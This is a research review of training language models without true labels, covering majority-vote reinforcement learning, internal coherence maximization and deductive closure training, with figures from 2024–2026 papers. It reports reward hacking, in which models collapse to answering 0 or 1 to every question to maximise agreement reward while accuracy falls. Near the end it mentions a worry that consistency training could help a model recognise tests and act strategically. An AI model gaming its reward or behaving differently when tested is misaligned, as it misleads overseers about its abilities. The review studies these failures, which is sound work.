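The clearest evidence that majority-vote training does more than sharpen a model's answers is a rise in majority accuracy on held-out questions. Majority accuracy rises only if the right answer becomes the most common one on some questions where a wrong answer was before, and sharpening alone can't cause that. A rise in accuracy on held-out questions shows that training on some questions changed the answers to others, which the single-question argument can't explain. But single-sample accuracy on new questions will also rise if the model has only learned to give its most common answer more often on every question.

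### The gains

TTRL raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, according to figures cited in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). When He and colleagues repeated the method on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a vote over 1,024 samples from the same model was right on 50.8% of the problems before training, and single samples were right 68.1% of the time after it. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. Sharpening alone could not have raised single-sample accuracy above that of the original vote, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

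Both tests used the same questions for training and testing, so neither measures performance on new ones. Both also used Qwen models, and Wilson and colleagues warn that these improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Part of the gain may come from skills or memorized problems that almost any training would draw out.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and measured its single-sample accuracy on new questions from three separate competitions. With each set, vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak. With two of the sets, that peak matched the one reached by training on true answers. With the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, vote training reached about 75% of the final accuracy of training on true answers.

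Results vary more across other models. Wilson and colleagues collected published comparisons and calculated that vote training achieved 98% of the gain from true labels for Qwen2.5-3B, 69% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 55% for Qwen3-14B-Base. The Llama model gained little either way, rising from 56.2% to 59.1% with vote training and to 60.4% with true labels. All of these are single-sample results, which sharpening could produce.

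Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* Over long runs in maths and science, only the model with extra pretraining on maths kept improving when trained on majority votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its reward went up. Vote training did improve the base version of the same Llama model after they fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, and improved it more if they had also pretrained it on 52 billion tokens of maths text. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help.

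### Collapse

On DAPO, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained reached its best accuracy after 400 to 600 steps, then got much worse just as its reward jumped. In the outputs, they found what looked like random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This can happen because the reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gives the same answer to every question gets the maximum reward.

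The same thing has happened with other models. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions and saw a temporary gain, then a collapse after 500 steps. By step 846, the model answered 0 to every question. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its samples agreed on 0.

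Majority-vote training can make a model almost completely confident, as measured by how often it repeats an answer, while leaving it almost always wrong. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes how Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer 1 regardless of the question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00. By the end, the model was right only on the roughly 2.4% of questions whose answer is 1. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on the 2025 AIME, where nearly all its majority votes were wrong from the start. Agreement among its samples approached 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero.

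He et al. compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's own certainty, tuning each to try to avoid collapse. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Two of the certainty rewards led the model to repeat itself, and one led it to write very short answers, while majority voting declined more slowly. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

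Sampling more answers did not help in these runs. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with 8 or fewer. A larger sample measures the model's preference more accurately, but it also strengthens the push towards that preference.

Training stayed stable over 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. think a small set changes the model's behaviour mainly on those problems, not its general habits. This would explain why TTRL, which trains on small test sets, reports steady gains.

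Anyone using this method has to know when to stop training. Shafayat et al. suggest tracking accuracy on a small labelled set, which works but requires external labels again. He et al. propose using the "model collapse step", the point at which the rewards almost never match those that true answers would give, to predict how much a model will gain from training with true labels. They describe this measure as label-free, but by their definition, computing it requires the true answers. A sudden jump in the reward is a warning sign that needs no labels, but in the DAPO run it happened at the same time as the fall in accuracy, so it may come too late to prevent damage.

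Co-rewarding, a method from 2025, makes the reward harder to exploit by also asking each question in different words. In the version He and colleagues describe, an answer earns one point for matching the majority on the original question and another for matching the majority on the rephrased one. This should reduce mistakes that depend on wording, but it cannot rule out a constant answer, since a model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every rephrasing.

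He et al. conclude that rewards of this kind can't scale indefinitely, because they can't consistently take a model beyond what it already knows. They see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as running a program, checking a formal proof, or testing predictions against unlabelled text. They also tried a number puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When the model checked its own solutions, its accuracy kept rising, even though its checks became temporarily less reliable around step 200.

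### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

The sharpening argument doesn't explain why some wrong majorities become right. It also doesn't explain why accuracy on two competitions went up when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that the argument treats each question separately, while training adds up the changes from many questions and applies them to one shared set of weights. They estimate that in a batch of 64 to 128 questions, each question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong target therefore has little effect on the model's answers to its own question, and it does harm only if the errors from many wrong targets push the weights in a common direction.

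To test this, they needed to compare the update that votes produce with the one that true labels would produce. For each sampled answer, they recorded the gradient, the direction to move the model's weights to make that answer more likely. An update is a sum of these gradients, weighted according to the rewards, so they could calculate both updates from the same set of answers.

They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Expecting a cosine of 1 would be unfair, because even two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions. So they split the questions at random into halves A and B and calculated three cosines:

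- *X* compares the vote update from A with the true-label update from B.
- *Y* compares the true-label updates from A and B.
- *Z* compares the vote updates from A and B.

If *X* is about equal to *Y*, votes agree with true labels about as much as true labels agree with themselves. The ratio *X* / √(*YZ*) estimates the cosine between the two average updates, correcting for the limited number of questions.

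| Model | True labels vs. true labels (*Y*) | Votes vs. true labels (*X*) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

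The corrected cosine is close to 1 for all five models, though sampling error can push it above 1. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The vote update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong target.

These comparisons leave out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because true labels produce no update there. Votes still produce updates, and on a question the model never gets right, the vote can only reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues restored these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the sideways part of the update in that batch grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the true-label update. A training set full of very hard questions would produce more of this sideways movement.

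### When errors cancel

The vote update can be split into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. Wilson and colleagues call a reduction in the first part shrinkage, which only makes the step smaller, much like a lower learning rate. They call the second part misdirection, which turns the model away from where true labels would take it.

Let *R* be the size of the misdirection divided by the size of the true-label update. Their formula is:

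*R*² = ε × (*s*ₑ² / *s*_g²) × [1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (*B* − 1)ρ_g]

Here *B* is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with wrong targets. The typical size of one question's error is *s*ₑ, and the typical size of its true-label gradient is *s*_g. The alignment terms ρₑ and ρ_g are the average similarity in direction between different questions' errors and between their true-label gradients, respectively.

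The formula follows from how arrows add up. The sum of 100 arrows of equal length is typically about 10 times as long as one arrow if they point in random directions, and 100 times as long if they all point the same way. True-label gradients point slightly in the same direction, so in a large batch their sum becomes longer than a sum of unrelated errors.

Suppose that 30% of the targets are wrong, the two sizes are equal and ρ_g is 0.02. With a batch of 256, the denominator is 1 + 255 × 0.02 = 6.1. If the errors are unaligned, *R*² = 0.3 / 6.1, so *R* is about 0.22. If the errors have an alignment of 0.045, the numerator is 1 + 75.8 × 0.045 = 4.41, so *R*² = 0.3 × 4.41 / 6.1 and *R* is about 0.47. The table adds a smaller and a larger batch.

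| Questions in the batch | *R* with unaligned errors | *R* with error alignment 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Larger batches keep reducing the misdirection towards zero if the errors are unaligned, even though three in ten targets are still wrong. But no batch size can reduce it below ε × (*s*ₑ / *s*_g) × √(ρₑ / ρ_g) = 0.3 × √2.25 = 0.45 if the errors are aligned.

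Random marking mistakes shrink the average update without changing its direction, provided each reward is flipped independently with a probability ε below one half. The average update is then exactly (1 − 2ε) times the true-label update. Training compares each answer with the others to the same question, so only the difference between their rewards matters. With ε = 0.3, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong answer gets 0.3. The difference is 0.4 instead of 1, so the average update is 40% as large.

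The measurements support the idea that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. On questions that Qwen3-4B-Base tended to get right, the true-label gradients had an alignment of 0.022. The errors from voting had an alignment of 0.0004, about the same as a reward with random values. Wilson and colleagues also corrupted true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. Flipping about 20% of the labels at random left the corrected cosine at 1.01. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by this rule lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true-label one. The formula for *R* understates this last kind of harm because it counts only errors at right angles to the true-label update, not those directly opposed to it.

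Rahman and colleagues found a similar tolerance over whole training runs, at least in some models. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% of the labels replaced, but Llama models did worse once half were wrong. The Llama models seemed to memorise wrong answers about as easily as right ones. The wrong labels were fixed in advance, so a model could not earn more reward by drifting towards the same answer for every question, as it can when it votes on its own targets.

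### True labels still end ahead

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with majority votes as labels and once with true labels. After 20 steps, they tested both versions on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true labels. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels.

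Training on votes achieved about 90% of the single-sample gain, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Most of what the model learned from votes was to commit to answers it already preferred. The rest of the gain goes beyond sharpening, and it was larger on the hardest problems. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of those 134 problems, and after vote training it was right on 13 of the 66 (20%). About 7% would change through sampling luck alone. Of the other 68 problems, only 3 went from right to wrong.

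Vote training and true-label training give different results, which is puzzling if each vote update points the same way as a true-label update. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap. Wilson and colleagues found a partial explanation in how errors build up over time. Between steps, the errors had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-label gradients. This weak common direction made the total error grow slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but they measured it over only nine steps.

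A good match at the start also doesn't guarantee a good result. The corrected cosine for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 0.997, yet the model got worse at maths in Rahman and colleagues' long runs.

The theory and the collapses are probably compatible. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, while most of the collapses came after hundreds. Early on, a model's wrong majorities are specific to each question and largely cancel. If one answer, such as 0 or 1, starts winning the vote on many unrelated questions, the errors all push the model towards that answer and no longer cancel. The model then gives that answer more often, so it wins even more votes. The run that ended with the model answering 1 to every question fits this account, although nobody measured how aligned its errors were during training.

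### Would errors from one false document cancel?

Wilson and colleagues did not test this, because they trained only on maths problems, with no documents. They expect majority voting to fail when errors recur across many questions, as with common misconceptions, or when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. By that criterion, errors from one false document should not cancel out.

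If an article gives the wrong death toll for a flood, every target that depends on that number will also be wrong. These errors should push the weights in similar directions, and each further pass through the data would do so again.

This might not show up in any single update. In the earlier example, where false documents made 2% of the targets wrong, a batch of 256 would contain about five wrong targets, usually from different documents. Errors about a flood and an election are unlikely to push the update in the same direction, so the overall update could stay close to the one true labels would give, and the model could still learn the wrong death toll.

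Facts also differ from maths in how much one question can help another. Practice on one maths problem can improve how a model works through the next, so the rest of a batch can correct a wrong target. But a model can't learn how many people died in a particular flood from articles about other events. If other questions always overrode a question's own target, a model could not have learned the details of the 2025 disasters from its training either. Because a model can learn individual facts, it can also learn a false one from a wrong target.

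Larger batches or more documents on other subjects would therefore do little to correct the death toll. A second, independent account of the flood could help, because training on its targets would push the model towards the right number.

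## Labelling statements true or false by coherence

Coherence methods compare a model's answers to different questions, whereas majority-vote training compares its answers to the same question. If one answer is that Australia elected its first prime minister in 1977, and another is that an elected prime minister led the country through the Second World War, at least one is false. Coherence methods use such conflicts to label a set of statements true or false, then prompt or train the model with those labels. They don't need documents and are meant to work without an answer key.

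Training on labels can elicit knowledge, which means getting a model to show what it already represents, or it can teach the model something new. True labels can do both, but a model's own labels can't add outside facts.

### How a model predicts each label from the others

Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). ICM starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. The model reads a list of statements with their current labels, then gives a probability to "True" and to "False" for one more statement. A set of labels scores well if the model finds each label likely given all the others and if few labels contradict each other:

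*U*(*D*) = α × Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other statements and their labels) − *I*(*D*)

Here *D* is the set of statements *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ. The sum is called mutual predictability. *I*(*D*) counts the pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, such as "two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be correct". The weight α was between 20 and 50 in the experiments.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

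1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4. The table shows the scores for four ways of labelling them, with α = 50 and invented probabilities.

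| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Rule violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 60% | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 30% | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 95% | 4 | −14 |

The first row is the sensible labelling. The second reverses every label. It follows a single principle just as strictly, and scores lower only because the model has learned what "harmless" means. In the third row, the two pairs follow opposite principles, so the labels are poor predictors of one another.

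The last row wins, although it is absurd. After a run of "True" labels the model expects another one, and the penalty (the formula counts each clashing pair twice) is too small to outweigh that. Wen and colleagues did find that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly:

1. Give a few statements, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another statement, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds more likely given the rest.
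3. If the new label clashes with an old one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks from 10 towards 0.01 as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 lets the search escape a poor labelling early on and makes the search stricter later. Because the repair comes before the decision to keep or reject the result, one correct new label can overturn older wrong ones. In one test where all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

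### Results against true labels and human labels

Wen and colleagues gave the finished labels to Llama 3.1 base models, as examples in a prompt or as training data. The models had to judge worked solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K and answers to the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. They also had to pick the more helpful and harmless of two assistant replies from Alpaca, and say which of two blog posts a man had written.

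| Task | True labels | Crowd workers' labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Assistant replies | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | 77.0% |

ICM came within about a point of true labels on all three tasks that had them. It also beat the crowd workers on assistant replies. Each training label for that task came from one person, though, while the test labels were the majority view of four people. So ICM beat noisy human labels, which is easier than matching true labels. On the blog posts, five hired annotators were right only about 60% of the time.

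All of these gains come from eliciting abilities the model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this limit with a deliberately impossible task, in which the "better" poem of each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, since mentioning the sun is not part of how the model judges poems.

ICM's labels worked better in prompts than labels the researchers had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The researchers guess that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, its wrong labels probably repeat mistakes the model is already inclined to make, which makes them easy to learn from and hard to detect.

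### Training a reward model for Claude

A reward model scores an assistant's replies during reinforcement learning, and developers usually train it on human preferences. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a first experiment in which ICM supplied the labels for a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku. This model scored higher on RewardBench, a test of reward models, than a counterpart trained on human labels. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model also rated the assistant trained with the ICM-labelled reward model above the one trained with its counterpart.

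The current version of the paper repeats the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs of replies. These were too long to fit into one prompt, so Wen and colleagues split them into groups, fine-tuned a model on all but one group, and had it relabel the remaining one. The resulting reward model averaged 79% on RewardBench, better than one trained on 512 human labels but worse than one trained on 5,000. On two of the hardest parts of the test, most reward models scored close to chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet model with 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so the human labels had apparently supplied something that the model could not produce by itself.

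They then trained one assistant with each reward model. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The judge was the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so the scores measure how well the replies matched that model's standards and are only weak evidence of whether the replies were factually right.

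### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues analysed ICM in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). They measured the gap between a model's accuracy with no examples in its prompt and with many correctly labelled ones, then tested how much of that gap could be closed by methods that use less compute than ICM.

Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap. Random labels carry no information about which statements are true, so this part of the gain must come from showing the model what the task looks like. The low scores without examples therefore underestimated how accurately the models could label statements. The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which made the scores worse because Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word after a space.

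A simple combination of two steps closed 83–100% of the gap. The model labels some statements. For each question, the trainer marks the highest-scoring answer and any that agree with it as true, and the rest as false. These labelled statements serve as examples for labelling the next batch. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels recovered 91–99% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct labels. The method never calculates mutual predictability, but it may raise it indirectly because each batch of labels depends on the one before.

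These results used about 2,000 training examples, like the original experiments. For maths solutions and assistant replies, Shrivastava and colleagues could use up to about 30,000. With the extra data, training on true labels raised accuracy by roughly 10 more points. The label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the extra data still brought no gain.

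This is likely because 2,000 true labels mostly elicit what a model already represents, while 30,000 also teach it something. If so, matching true labels on a small training set is much less impressive than it sounds. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM itself on the large sets. It might hold up better than the simple methods, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

They had trouble getting ICM to work. With the published code and settings that the original team confirmed, label accuracy on the assistant replies rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts it peaked near 65% and drifted down to 60%. As in majority-vote training, stopping at the peak would require true labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, one member of the original team had replicated the findings independently, with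 different code and a Claude model.

ICM is also slow, because the model has to predict every existing label again at each step. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas the simple method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

A more serious problem with the TruthfulQA result is that its logical rule uses the answer key. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if the key gives them the same label, and opposite labels if it does not. For example, the key gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label as answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government, so the rule allows only "all true" or "all false". A model that can identify London as a capital can then get all four right, even if it has no information about Saint Petersburg. Shrivastava and colleagues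 used the same rule for comparison, so neither group's TruthfulQA figures are evidence about training without labels. The rules for the maths solutions and the assistant replies do not have this flaw.

### When something else is easier to see than truth

A coherent set of labels may follow a principle other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the data contains other principles that labels could follow. To save compute, they left out ICM and instead fed a model's labels back to it as examples. They also tested probes on the model's activations, including contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the activations that gives confident, opposite scores to a claim followed by "Yes" and the same claim followed by "No".

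For each maths problem, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues then added a distraction that favoured one solution at random:

- A line in the prompt reported that a professor had given that solution's answer. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy.
- The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy.
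- The solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

The professor's opinion probably did the most harm because the model detects it most readily. Odd punctuation and tense are equally consistent signals, but they seem to affect the model less.

Political statements gave a starker result. Canavan and colleagues took fact-checked claims whose political leaning, left or right, was unrelated to their truth, and asked the model whether each claim was factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth. The methods had elicited something the model does represent, but the wrong thing, and a trainer without an answer key would have had no sign of the error.

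Another weakness of CCS probes is that they can find a direction that separates two groups of claims but cannot tell which group is true, as with the mirror-image labelling in the four-statement example. The experimenters chose whichever reading scored better against the true labels.

The balance of correct and incorrect solutions in the training set also matters. CCS and a related probe became much worse at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones when every training solution was correct. When every training solution was incorrect, they did as well as with a balanced set or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. Statements drawn from good documents would be mostly true, so training on them would create the kind of imbalance that hurt the probes.

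Some political claims have no factual answer, such as the claim that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty. Ideally, a method would give these middling scores and reserve extreme scores for maths solutions that are clearly right or wrong. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed equal numbers of political claims and maths solutions, then calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from variation among the maths solutions. The figure approaches 100% if the political claims all get middling scores, and is 50% if both kinds get the same spread of scores. Every method without true labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that were good at the maths, which means their scores were about as extreme for political claims as for maths solutions.

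Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines many probes, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. The second adds labelled data from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, to steer the method towards truth rather than other patterns. Each helped on some tests. Combinations of one type of probe were the only methods that did not favour politics over truth on the fact-checked claims. But neither remedy worked reliably across the tests, and the second needs external labels, even if they are easy to obtain.

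The tests did not include fine-tuning, which might behave differently, and mixing school maths with political values is artificial. The professor's remark and the political claims are closer to what a trainer would meet in practice.

### Deductive closure training

Deductive closure training (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, relies more heavily on logic. A model writes a "seed" statement, then other statements that the seed implies or contradicts. It estimates the probability that each statement is true, judging each one separately. The trainer then picks the most probable set of labels in which, if the seed is true, everything it implies is true and everything it contradicts is false.

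Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the seed "Australia elected its first prime minister in 1977" a 60% probability of being true. The seed implies that Australia had no elected prime minister in 1950, which the model gives 10%. It contradicts the claim that Australians elected one in 1943, which the model gives 70%. If the seed is true, the 1950 claim must be true and the 1943 claim false, so the labels have a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.018. If the seed is false, the most probable labels make the 1950 claim false and the 1943 claim true, with a joint probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.252. The method therefore labels the seed false, although the model rated it more likely true than false.

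Akyürek and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. Accuracy rose from 71.7% with a four-example prompt to 83.5% after the model was trained on its own labels. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached 77.5%, so that step seems to account for about half of the gain, although results varied by about three points across runs. Fine-tuning on 20 ground-truth labels gave 77.2%.

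They also prove that a simplified version, without the consistency step, must help under two conditions. The seeds must be right with at least some probability *p*\*, and seeing a correct related answer must multiply the model's chance of answering a question correctly by at least 1/*p*\* on average. If seeds are right 80% of the time, a correct seed must raise a 40% chance to at least 50%. Training then gives at least a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance, even if wrong seeds never lead to a right answer, and exceeding either minimum improves on the original 40%. The result depends mostly on the first condition, which assumes that the model is usually right about the surrounding facts.

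When the model writes the seeds, the method elicits the model's knowledge and extends it by deduction. The method can also use a trusted document as the seed and fix it as true, which teaches the model new facts and their consequences. If the document contained errors, the method would teach those and their consequences too, because it would discard whatever contradicted them.

### Consistent and still false

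The 1977 error was easy to correct because the model's other beliefs contradicted it. Suppose instead that the model holds a consistent set of false beliefs. It still gives 60% to the seed, but it gives 80% to the claim that Australia had no elected prime minister in 1950 and only 20% to the claim about 1943. Labelling the seed true gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384, while labelling it false gives at most 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256. The method therefore labels the false seed true and trains the model on its false consequences too.

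Common misconceptions can easily be coherent, because people who repeat a false claim often repeat the claims that support it. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple label-free methods may fail when a widespread human belief is consistent, prominent and wrong.

Pres and colleagues, who describe sycophancy as a failure of consistency, make the best general case for optimizing consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only across several answers. For example, a model may learn a fact but keep giving answers that the fact rules out. Pres and colleagues propose scoring groups of answers together, with one framework covering everything from reworded questions to a model's descriptions of its own behaviour.

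One objection they consider is that someone still has to specify which answers should agree, which may be as hard as specifying the right answers. They reply that checking two answers for a conflict is usually easier than producing a good answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. Another objection is that a model could satisfy the objective by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They accept this risk and recommend either training on ordinary data and rewards at the same time or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. They leave open how much flexibility a model would lose, but think some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile for a model that explains itself reliably.

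A more speculative worry is that pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested and behave strategically. Pres and colleagues think this risk needs separate safety tests, but they expect consistent models to be easier to oversee on balance.

None of these replies shows that consistency leads to truth, and Pres and colleagues do not claim that it does. They say the approach doesn't require teaching new behaviour, only constraining what models can already do. Their example of a newly learned fact, that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, is false, because several emperors have followed him. A model could learn this claim, reject everything that contradicts it and still satisfy the objective completely.

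*Are Language Models Rational?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, argues that people should have coherent beliefs because they aim to represent a coherent world, whereas a language model learns from text that is generally incoherent. To make such a model coherent, training has to favour some of the views in that text over others, and the views that best support each other need not be the most accurate.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of when the answers that coherence favours will be right. It defines coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers together. The most coherent set can differ from the set made by choosing the most likely answer to each question. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on fries,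 at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, although it is not the favourite for either food. In the same way, a tightly linked set of false beliefs could be the most coherent set of answers.

ICM optimizes a closely related quantity, but it predicts each label from all the others, while coherence predicts each answer only from those before it. Both rely on pretraining for guidance. Qiu and colleagues prove that their accuracy guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are closest to those of the true answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice. That makes it a sensible starting point, but the approximation may still be poor on a particular subject.

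Their guarantee also uses labels. Let *L* be the number of bits needed to describe the true answers using the model's probabilities, and let *N* be the number of labelled examples. With probability 1 − δ, the method they analyse has an accuracy of at least:

1 − √[(4*L* + 2 log₂ *e* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*]

If *L* is 100 bits and δ is 5%, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 80% with 10,000 labels, about 36% with 1,000, and nothing with 100. Misconceptions make *L* larger, since a true answer adds about 10 bits if the model gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. For training with no labels at all, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence would lead to the same result.
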